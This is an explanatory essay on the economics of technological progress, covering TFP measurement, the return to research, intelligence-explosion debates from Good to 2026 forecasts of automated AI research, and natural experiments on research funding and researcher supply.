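# Why there is no good causal theory of technological progress, and what that means for forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

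## What would a causal theory of technological progress have to explain?

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce or do with given resources, through new or better methods and products. For example, a new variety of wheat may give a farmer a larger harvest from the same field and the same hours of work, or a new treatment may save a patient whose cancer would have killed her fifty years ago. Economists have studied the subject closely since the 1950s because it seems to account for much of the long-run growth in output per worker.

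Many people who work on AI expect AI systems to take over much of the work of research, and some of them forecast that decades of progress would then happen within a few years. This forecast can be right only if more research would cause enough additional progress and no shortage of anything else would hold it back. To judge the forecast, we need a causal theory, meaning an account of how an outcome would change if one of its causes changed, and why.

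### What counts as progress, and how economists measure it

Technological progress includes two processes with different causes. Invention creates new methods and products, while diffusion spreads existing ones to new people and places. The economist Ricardo Hausmann, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Technology* (2014), reports that economists agree almost unanimously that, mineral wealth aside, most of the income gap between rich and poor countries comes from technology, not capital or education. Rich countries already have that technology, so the gap is largely a matter of diffusion. An AI system that designed better drugs would speed up invention but would not by itself get the drugs into a rural clinic. A forecast of "faster progress" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster specifies which process will speed up.

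Within a single field, researchers can often count something physical, such as transistors on a chip or bushels of corn per acre, but the whole economy has no such unit. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that it is hard to say what counts as one idea, so they define it by convention as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage.

Economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) as a proxy for technology as a whole. TFP is a residual, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), calculates it by dividing an index of output by a combined index of labour and capital. In 2025 the output of private nonfarm businesses rose 2.6% and their combined inputs rose 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. A chapter in a National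 Academies volume traces the use of this residual to early postwar work, which led to claims such as that technological advance explained 80% of US productivity growth. Such a figure measures the size of the residual but doesn't show what produced it.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, total factor productivity (TFP) reflects technological change together with efficiency gains, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and other factors. If workers leave badly run firms for well-run ones, TFP rises even though nobody has invented anything. The Bureau estimates that TFP grew 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007, 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% from 2019 to 2025, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether invention slowed and then recovered. The Bureau also treats accumulated research and development as a kind of capital, so some of what research contributes is counted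 as an input, not as TFP growth. Bloom and colleagues had to add that part back before they could use TFP growth to measure what research achieves.

### Why a trend does not identify a cause

Economists express the strength of a cause as an elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y / ∂log X. If it is constant at 0.5, doubling X multiplies Y by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The return to research, r, is a long-run elasticity, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises permanently by 1%.

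The phrase "other inputs held fixed" matters because inputs interact. Some are substitutes, which can replace each other, as a simulation can sometimes replace a crash test. Others are complements, which are of little use without each other. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the example of an AI system that designs products, which is worth far more where someone can quickly build prototypes. When one complement stays scarce while the others multiply, it becomes a bottleneck, and adding more of the others helps less and less.

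An elasticity is a claim about cause and effect, and two trends moving together are not enough to establish it. Suppose technology has grown 1.25% a year for several generations while research effort has grown 4% a year.

One possible explanation is that research causes the progress. If so, 4% annual growth in research produces 4 × r percent annual growth in technology. For technology to grow 1.25% a year, r must be 1.25/4, or about 0.31.

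In the rival story, technology improves over time as people refine their tools in the course of ordinary work. Research budgets don't affect the pace, so r is zero. Societies hire more researchers as they grow richer, much as they hire more musicians.

The two series look the same whether research causes progress or progress simply arrives with time. The cases differ if research effort rises to ten times its expected path and stays there. If research causes progress, technology eventually reaches 10^0.31, or about 2, times the level it otherwise would have, a gain equal to more than half a century of growth at the old rate. If progress arrives with time, the extra research has no effect on technology.

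Mixtures of the two stories fit equally well. Let g₀ be the growth that would occur anyway. The record then requires only that

1.25 = g₀ + 4r,

and any pair of values on that line will do. With g₀ at 0.65% a year, r is 0.15, and a tenfold rise in research multiplies technology by about 1.4. Another century of the same smooth trends would not narrow the choice, because each new year repeats the same equation. What would narrow it is a change in research effort that came about for reasons unrelated to technology or wealth, for instance a government that cut research budgets in some regions and not in others to settle a quarrel about taxes. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, and they speak of "identifying" a cause when they can separate its effect from everything that usually moves with it.

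The invented numbers are close to the American ones. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth stayed flat or fell. They conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, because progress per researcher has dropped by a factor of 41. In doing so, they assume that research was driving growth. Someone who believed that progress arrives with time would conclude from the same figures that adding researchers had made no difference. The pure form of that belief is hard to accept for a field like semiconductors, where transistors would be unlikely to shrink without engineers. For the economy as a whole, it is much less clear which point on the line is right.

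### Five tests

Even a sound estimate of r from past data would not be enough to predict the effects of automated research, because automation would change research in ways that past growth in research did not. A theory has to pass five tests before anyone can use it to predict AI-driven acceleration.

A causal theory would have to explain how technological progress responds to very large increases in research effort. American research effort has grown greatly, but slowly. At 4.3% a year, it takes about 54 years to grow tenfold. That slow growth offers little evidence about how much researchers would duplicate each other's work if effort grew tenfold within two or three years, putting many more of them on the same problems at once. The value of r also doesn't determine the timing of the response. An r of 0.31 is equally compatible with an immediate tenfold speedup in progress that fades quickly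 and an initial doubling that fades slowly.

A causal theory would also have to explain how the effect of better researchers compares with the effect of more researchers. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which is in effect a count of researchers of ordinary human ability. AI could add to that count by running many copies of a system, but it could also supply systems more able than any person. The historical count doesn't show how many additional researchers would match a given increase in ability. A more capable system might do the work of three of its predecessors in drug design and three hundred in pure mathematics, or the reverse. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones calls this missing quantity the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he has built a model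 to quantify it.

A causal theory would also have to explain what happens when some research inputs grow and others stay fixed. In the past, most inputs grew together. Bloom and colleagues start from a measure of research spending that covers equipment as well as people, so an r estimated from it describes what happens when everything grows at once. AI would greatly increase the amount of thinking but leave many other inputs unchanged. Suppose a project needs six months of thought followed by six months of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if AI does the thinking instantly, the speed-up is only 2 unless someone shortens the experiments or finds a way to do without them. In Jones's model, the outcome in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the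 bottlenecks are. For AI research itself, Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power for experiments, and data among the inputs that could run short.

The theory must explain how returns change as technology advances, since they can rise as well as fall. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two areas of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip. If it already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, even the best programmer can at most double that. They also note that the convenient way to estimate r, dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort as in the two-story example, is exact only while technology grows at a steady rate. They do not expect growth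 to stay steady if AI moves progress off its past trend, which is the case forecasters care about.

Last, a theory must establish how far results from one field apply to others. Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the strength of diminishing returns, for a range of fields. They assume that the growth rate is proportional to research effort, which makes r equal to 1/β. The last two columns below are calculated from their estimates.

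| Field | β | Implied r | Eventual effect of ten times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 | × 100,000 |
| Cotton yields, version 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | × 2.5 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 | × 2.0 |
| Corn yields, version 2 | 4.5 | 0.22 | × 1.7 |
| Corn yields, version 1 | 7.2 | 0.14 | × 1.4 |

The first row is not a realistic prediction, since transistors run into physical limits long before a factor of 100,000. Part of the spread also comes from the units, because doubling the transistors on a chip and doubling the corn from an acre are not the same amount of progress in any useful sense. Still, the differences are enormous, and they remain even within a single crop. In the second version of the cotton calculation, research became more productive over time, so the formula gives no finite return. A forecaster who estimates r for AI software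 and applies it to medicine needs a reason to think the two are alike.

### Doubters and defenders

Several people close to the subject deny that such a theory exists. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, thinks growth models are not adequate for extrapolating far beyond historical experience. He argues that economists have to simplify, and that they choose simplifications that do little harm in the setting a model was built to explain. The further someone takes the model from that setting, the more likely one of those simplifications is to do harm. He accepts that the models point towards faster growth, other things equal, but he won't conclude much more from them.

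Cunningham and colleagues, who build models of AI progress, acknowledge that "we have a poor understanding" of the returns to intelligence and of how humans and AI systems differ. They say that how human researchers, AI capabilities and experimental computing power combine to produce better algorithms depends on both. Their lead author, Tom Cunningham, had already called in *The Curve* (2025) for more theory of AI capabilities and more modelling of how they grow. Similar complaints come from outside AI research. When Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining innovation-driven growth, Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the economics of technology* (2025) called the winners fully deserving but the citation overstated, because such growth is "not yet fully explained".

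Others hold that standard growth theory gives a usable answer. Besiroglu, a researcher on the economics of computing, starts from two widely accepted propositions, that any number of people can use an idea without using it up and that more workers produce more ideas. Growth then depends on how fast the number of workers can rise. Human populations grow slowly, but AI systems able to do human work could multiply as fast as investors can pay for chips, so growth could speed up a great deal. He also thinks that because growth has accelerated before, as in the industrial revolution, people should judge the argument on its merits now rather than wait for watertight models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly fits a simple economic model of technological progress to the recent pace of AI software improvement and the growth in the number of researchers,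 then uses the result to assess whether automated AI research would keep accelerating.

Even Cunningham and colleagues partly agree. They argue that one elasticity, the response of algorithmic progress to AI capabilities, may be measurable without a full understanding of those capabilities. That is a good reply for someone who wants to know whether AI is currently speeding up AI research. It helps less with a change large enough to alter the elasticity itself, which they expect may happen.

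A usable answer need not be dramatic. The growth economist Charles Jones developed the kind of model that Besiroglu relies on. He accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). This does not strictly contradict Besiroglu, whose forecast is conditional on AI that can do most or all human tasks. Clancy granted that Besiroglu had described the growth models fairly, but the two disagreed about how much to trust those models under conditions so far from the data behind them.

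## How did AI forecasts come to depend on assumptions about technological progress?

### Good's inference

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is older than any attempt to put it into a growth model. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013).

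Good's premises imply that such a machine can design a better one, but not how much better. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the previous one, capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. The time between generations also matters, since fifty generations take about a year if each takes a week to build, and a century if each takes two years. Good therefore assumed that improvements would stay large and arrive quickly, and the passage gives no evidence for this.

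Other writers reached similar forecasts by extending historical trends. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this approach to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil accepted that every technology eventually slows down, but he expected new ones to take over in time to keep the overall trend exponential. These forecasts all assumed that a historical trend would continue, whereas Good's assumed only that a machine could design better machines.

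### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson started from past growth. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make other tools, and this feedback is part of ordinary growth. Sometimes a set of tools improves unusually fast, but such bursts usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have substantially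 changed the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had the right idea years before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry, so rivals could copy the best ideas and it was harder for a leader to pull far ahead.

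Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents. He thought a self-improving AI should be compared to the appearance of animal brains and human brains, and that farming set too low a standard. He put the most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, which he thought helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the concept, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on past wins any more than human teams that build tools do.

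Neither precedent is strong evidence. Engelbart's tools helped people write, share and organise their work, but people still did the thinking, so the most important part of the loop did not change. We can therefore learn little from his failure about a tool that replaces the researcher. Human brains are a single case, and natural selection produced them over a very long time without any research.

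Hanson also expected fast growth, with a world economy that doubled within months. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes a model that Hanson published in 1998, in which computers can run working copies of human brains and so turn capital into skilled labour. The two men disagreed mainly about the source of improvement. Hanson thought it would be a whole economy trading small innovations, while Yudkowsky thought a single system could outpace everyone else.

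### An unmeasured return

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reframed this dispute over precedents as a question about how much thinking ability an AI gains when it puts a given amount of thinking into designing better minds. He called this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

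Before that final run, Fermi had withdrawn a control rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Someone who extrapolated from those readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi understood how neutrons and uranium behave, so he predicted that it would keep rising. Yudkowsky complained that nobody understands thinking well enough to make the same kind of calculation for AI.

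One case he described was a "fizzle", in which k is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. If w units of work produce log(w) units of improvement, a thousand units of work produce about 6.908 units of improvement. Adding that improvement to the work raises the result to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and its growth has been roughly exponential over many decades. On this view, it makes no special difference if some of the researchers are AIs, and growth rises gradually as AIs do more of the world's mental work.

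Yudkowsky defended the case for an "explosion", which requires k to be well above 1 with little delay. He pointed out that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software. He also cited human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Estimating k from it requires the large assumption that whatever was hard for natural selection is also hard for engineers.

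Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its own curve for the return on reinvestment and say which historical observations would refute it. He didn't claim to have measured k.

### Growth economics enters

Growth economists already used a similar quantity and had some data for estimating it. Around 2020, reports on advanced AI began to use their models. David Roodman published one such report in 2020, and Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) for the funder Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Roodman and Davidson both built falling research productivity into their models.

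In such a model, every improvement in AI adds to the available research effort but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The return to research, r, measures which effect is stronger. Suppose AI does all the research, so a 1% improvement in AI adds 1% to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra effort eventually improves AI by more than 1%, and slows down if r is below 1. The threshold is the same as for k, but researchers can try to estimate r from the history of human research, though it is difficult to separate causes from trends.

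Fisher and Severini cite economics papers on AI from 2017 onwards. Most of these deal with wages, inequality, growth and productivity, and avoid terms such as "intelligence explosion". In 2025 and 2026, many more economists turned to the narrower question of whether automated AI research would speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues published their analysis in July 2026. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to several research sectors that improve one another, and included an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

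### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that nobody has justified the growth these forecasts require. He challenges the strong claim that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. A well-known 1960 model of this kind projected an infinite human population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion.

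Thorstad thinks several things would slow AI progress. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. He attributes this difficulty to the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. He also thinks a single bottleneck could halt progress. Physical limits also close off some routes to improvement, as they have with transistors.

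His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. This evidence depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. It isn't obvious whether ratings or odds better represent "intelligence".

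Thorstad is more persuasive when he answers the arguments on the other side. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made Good's missing step explicit, with the premise that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported it by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also equates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still couldn't have designed a computer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives more detailed reasons to expect fast improvement. One is that engineers could quickly simplify the first working copy of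 a human brain. Thorstad grants that the early gains might be rapid, but sees no reason to expect them to last.

Forethought argued in 2025 that, in growth models, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows how. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. But Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 5 for transistors, because chips improved so much more than research productivity fell. If every doubling of transistor density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite this fall. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that r is below 1.

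Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That answers Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck is enough to halt the process, but only if automation does advance that fast, which nobody has yet verified. His demand for evidence that rapid growth would last remains largely unmet, since an r above 1 today could fall below 1 after a few more doublings.

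### History or AI?

Fisher and Severini think the dispute over AI's effects has more to do with rival views of history than with AI. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who don't. In their account, the camps differ over whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological development tends to accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They say science can't prove an answer to any of these questions.

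The older debates fit this description well. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the right precedent was farming or the human brain, and no fact about software could have settled that. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, supplied much of the data for one of Kurzweil's books but drew S-curves where Kurzweil drew exponentials. Modis's curves could fail too. In 2005 he projected that internet use would level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at 92% and still rising.

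But Fisher and Severini's account doesn't fit everyone. The people discussed here don't divide over whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, which is a question about minds rather than history. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he still rejects the intelligence explosion. Much of the recent disagreement also concerns facts that AI companies could measure, such as how much computing power their experiments need. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, before most of the economic work on those questions. A narrower version of their point is still true, because a forecaster's view of history will influence how far they trust a past value of r to hold once AI does the research.

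### Forecasts in late 2026

AI forecasts now depend explicitly on a theory of progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They report that many leading AI researchers expect AI to have a greater effect than all earlier technological revolutions, and that this belief rests on the idea that AI will automate AI research.

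*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion more modestly than Thorstad does, as AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they claim only that one is possible given the evidence. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

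Their best-known forecast depends heavily on r. It uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain these conditions are. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and they have no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow the process. They also lack data on which research tasks will resist automation. The evidence on computing power is mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This obstacle is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but nobody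 outside the companies has the records needed to tell whether they can.

Other recent forecasts give such obstacles different weight. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research tasks in other sectors makes growth head to infinity within six years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. AI progress could instead be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes is central to Ord's analysis. Good's argument had left that time open, and Yudkowsky used delayed neutrons to illustrate it.

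Forecasters also disagree about how faster AI progress would affect the rest of technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Charles Jones, whose view is even further from Forethought's, forecasts modest economic effects.

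These forecasts differ most in their assumptions about substitution. Forecasters who predict faster progress assume that enough additional thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, laboratory time or factories, either by using them better or by finding ways around them. Those who predict slower progress assume that such shortages will limit it however many researchers there are. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a version of this disagreement in 2008, when Hanson stressed the thousands of small contributions that a tool needs from outside and Yudkowsky stressed what a mind could do by improving itself.

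## What do experiments show about the causes of innovation?

Forecasters disagree most about how much extra thinking can achieve while other inputs to research stay scarce. No government has ever tested this by doubling its research effort at random. But economists have measured how such inputs affect research by using natural experiments, in which funding rules, tax thresholds, wars or the fall of a state changed one input for some researchers and not for others.

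### Money

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes most of its research money by ranking applications. Committees of scientists score them, and each institute, which usually covers a disease or a body system, funds them in order until its budget runs out. An application that just makes the cutoff is about as good as one that just misses it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this to find research areas that had received extra money by chance. For each combination of disease, scientific topic and year, they looked at applications within 25 places of the cutoff, of which about half should win funding. If more than half did, the area received a windfall that had little to do with its scientific promise. If the windfalls had instead gone to promising areas, a windfall in the previous or following year would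 probably have predicted an area's current funding, but the researchers found that it did not.

An extra $10 million in public funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. The count includes related patents that don't cite the funded research, so it accounts for private work that public funding may displace. Over half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to more than five patents. A comparison that used all the variation in funding gave a larger and much more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more open to bias because funders may favor areas that are already promising. The extra money also went to scientists who had already written their proposals, so this design cannot capture any new people that a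 large increase announced in advance might draw into a field.

Governments can also make research cheaper and let firms decide how much to do. The United Kingdom gives smaller firms more generous tax relief on research, and it once changed the size limit. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared otherwise similar firms on either side of the new limit. The relief raised research spending and patenting for up to seven years. The results ruled out, at the 5% significance level, an increase in patenting of less than 2% for a 1% fall in the cost of research. Other firms working on similar technologies also innovated more.

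*Innovation output* (American Economic Association, 2023) describes a long-standing worry that companies relabel existing projects to claim the relief, or expand only their worst ones. The patent result matters because relabelling would raise reported spending without producing good patents.

This study is relevant to AI because automation would also lower the price of research, but the large effects came from firms that were short of cash. An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), had already suggested that the response was large because the firms were small and financially constrained. A firm with good projects it can't afford will respond strongly to a subsidy. A drug company with billions in the bank may respond much less, and may be waiting for clinical trials rather than money.

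Each of these studies covers a single programme. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that such results may not represent government support for research in general. By contrast, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every significant postwar change in research funding at five large US federal agencies. They classified the changes and tracked business productivity over the following years. They found that more nondefence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher productivity. In the December 2025 version, they estimate returns of 140 to 210%.

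These high returns don't mean that doubling government research would double productivity. A return is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of accumulated research, which equals the elasticity multiplied by the ratio of output to the research stock. As a made-up example, suppose the stock is worth 6% of a year's output and the elasticity is 0.1. The return is then 0.1/0.06, or 167%, because the stock is small relative to output. Yet doubling the stock would raise output by only about 7%, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. Forecasting the effect of a huge increase in research therefore requires the elasticity rather than the return.

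The weakness of this approach is that budgets change infrequently and productivity takes years to respond, while the rest of the economy keeps changing. In an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the returns at 150 to 300%. The upper end of their estimate has since fallen considerably. The think tank ITIF (2024) also reports that they found no significant effect of defence research on productivity, which they attribute to the public's slow access to the results. If they are right, the same spending can affect the wider economy very differently depending on who is allowed to use the results.

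### People and equipment

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, from German universities. Allied bombing later destroyed some university buildings and spared others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. When a science department lost 10% of its human capital, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and remained lower in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. Losing star scientists did far more damage than losing other scientists, which Waldinger attributes to their importance in attracting other good scientists.

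In earlier work on the same dismissals, however, he found that doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left, but that the colleagues who remained were no less productive. Scientists therefore seem to contribute to a department more through their own work, their teaching and the recruits they attract than by making their colleagues more productive. Many of the dismissed scientists also carried on working abroad, so the figures for departments such as Göttingen or Berlin don't measure the loss to the world as a whole.

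Equipment can still matter, despite the result on buildings. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the decline persisted. An instrument that someone spent ten years adapting to a single problem is much harder to replace than a lecture hall. Modern laboratory science depends much more on such instruments than physics and chemistry did in 1940, and an AI system doing laboratory research would depend on them too.

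### The Soviet mathematicians

All the evidence on people discussed so far comes from taking researchers away, while forecasts of automated research are about adding them. The best natural experiment on adding researchers began when the Soviet Union collapsed and more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studied what happened to the 29,392 American mathematicians already there.

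The émigrés were few but exceptionally able. Between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré in America published 27 papers, compared with 7 for the average American mathematician. They also brought knowledge that Americans didn't have. For decades, Soviet authorities had opened letters from abroad and restricted publication outside the country, and Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew the relevant work, and Diaconis expected the two of them to solve it.

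Because of this division of labour, Americans who had worked on Soviet-style subjects gained the most new ideas and also faced the most new competitors, while those in statistics were barely affected. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then tracked that person's output after 1992. An American whose work matched perfectly lost about 2.2 papers over 17 years compared with one whose work was unrelated, or about a third of what the average American published in that period. Younger mathematicians in the exposed fields became much more likely to stop publishing.

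New ideas did reach the Americans, and the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. But the number of university posts did not grow as fast as the supply of mathematicians. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading departments it fell. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the newcomers, and all refused. Journal space was also limited, as was the time leading mathematicians had to read other people's work.

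A comparison between countries supports this explanation. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those working on Soviet-style subjects suffered more where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians competed more heavily in international journals. The sample is small, but this is the pattern we would expect if academic posts and journal pages were both scarce.

The evidence that the influx hurt its direct competitors is strong, but the evidence that it failed to raise the total output of American mathematics is fairly weak. Borjas and Doran projected from earlier careers that the Americans would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans and the émigrés together published 9,245, of which 371 came from the émigrés. On these figures, the émigrés' papers replaced American ones without increasing the total. But the projection should have been most accurate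 for the Americans least exposed to the influx, and they published 39% more than it predicted. A different method, applied to the longer period from 1992 to 2008, put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction. It put the Americans' own shortfall at 149 papers a year, with a standard error of 167, so the true shortfall could easily be zero.

Counting papers is also a flawed way to measure progress, because if journals print a fixed number of pages, the count cannot rise much however many good theorems people prove. A flat count may mean that extra mathematicians added little to mathematics, or that better theorems pushed out worse ones. Borjas and Doran checked citations for signs of better quality and found a small increase that was not statistically significant. They call the case for a small gain plausible but weak, and note that a displaced proof might one day have led to something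 important.

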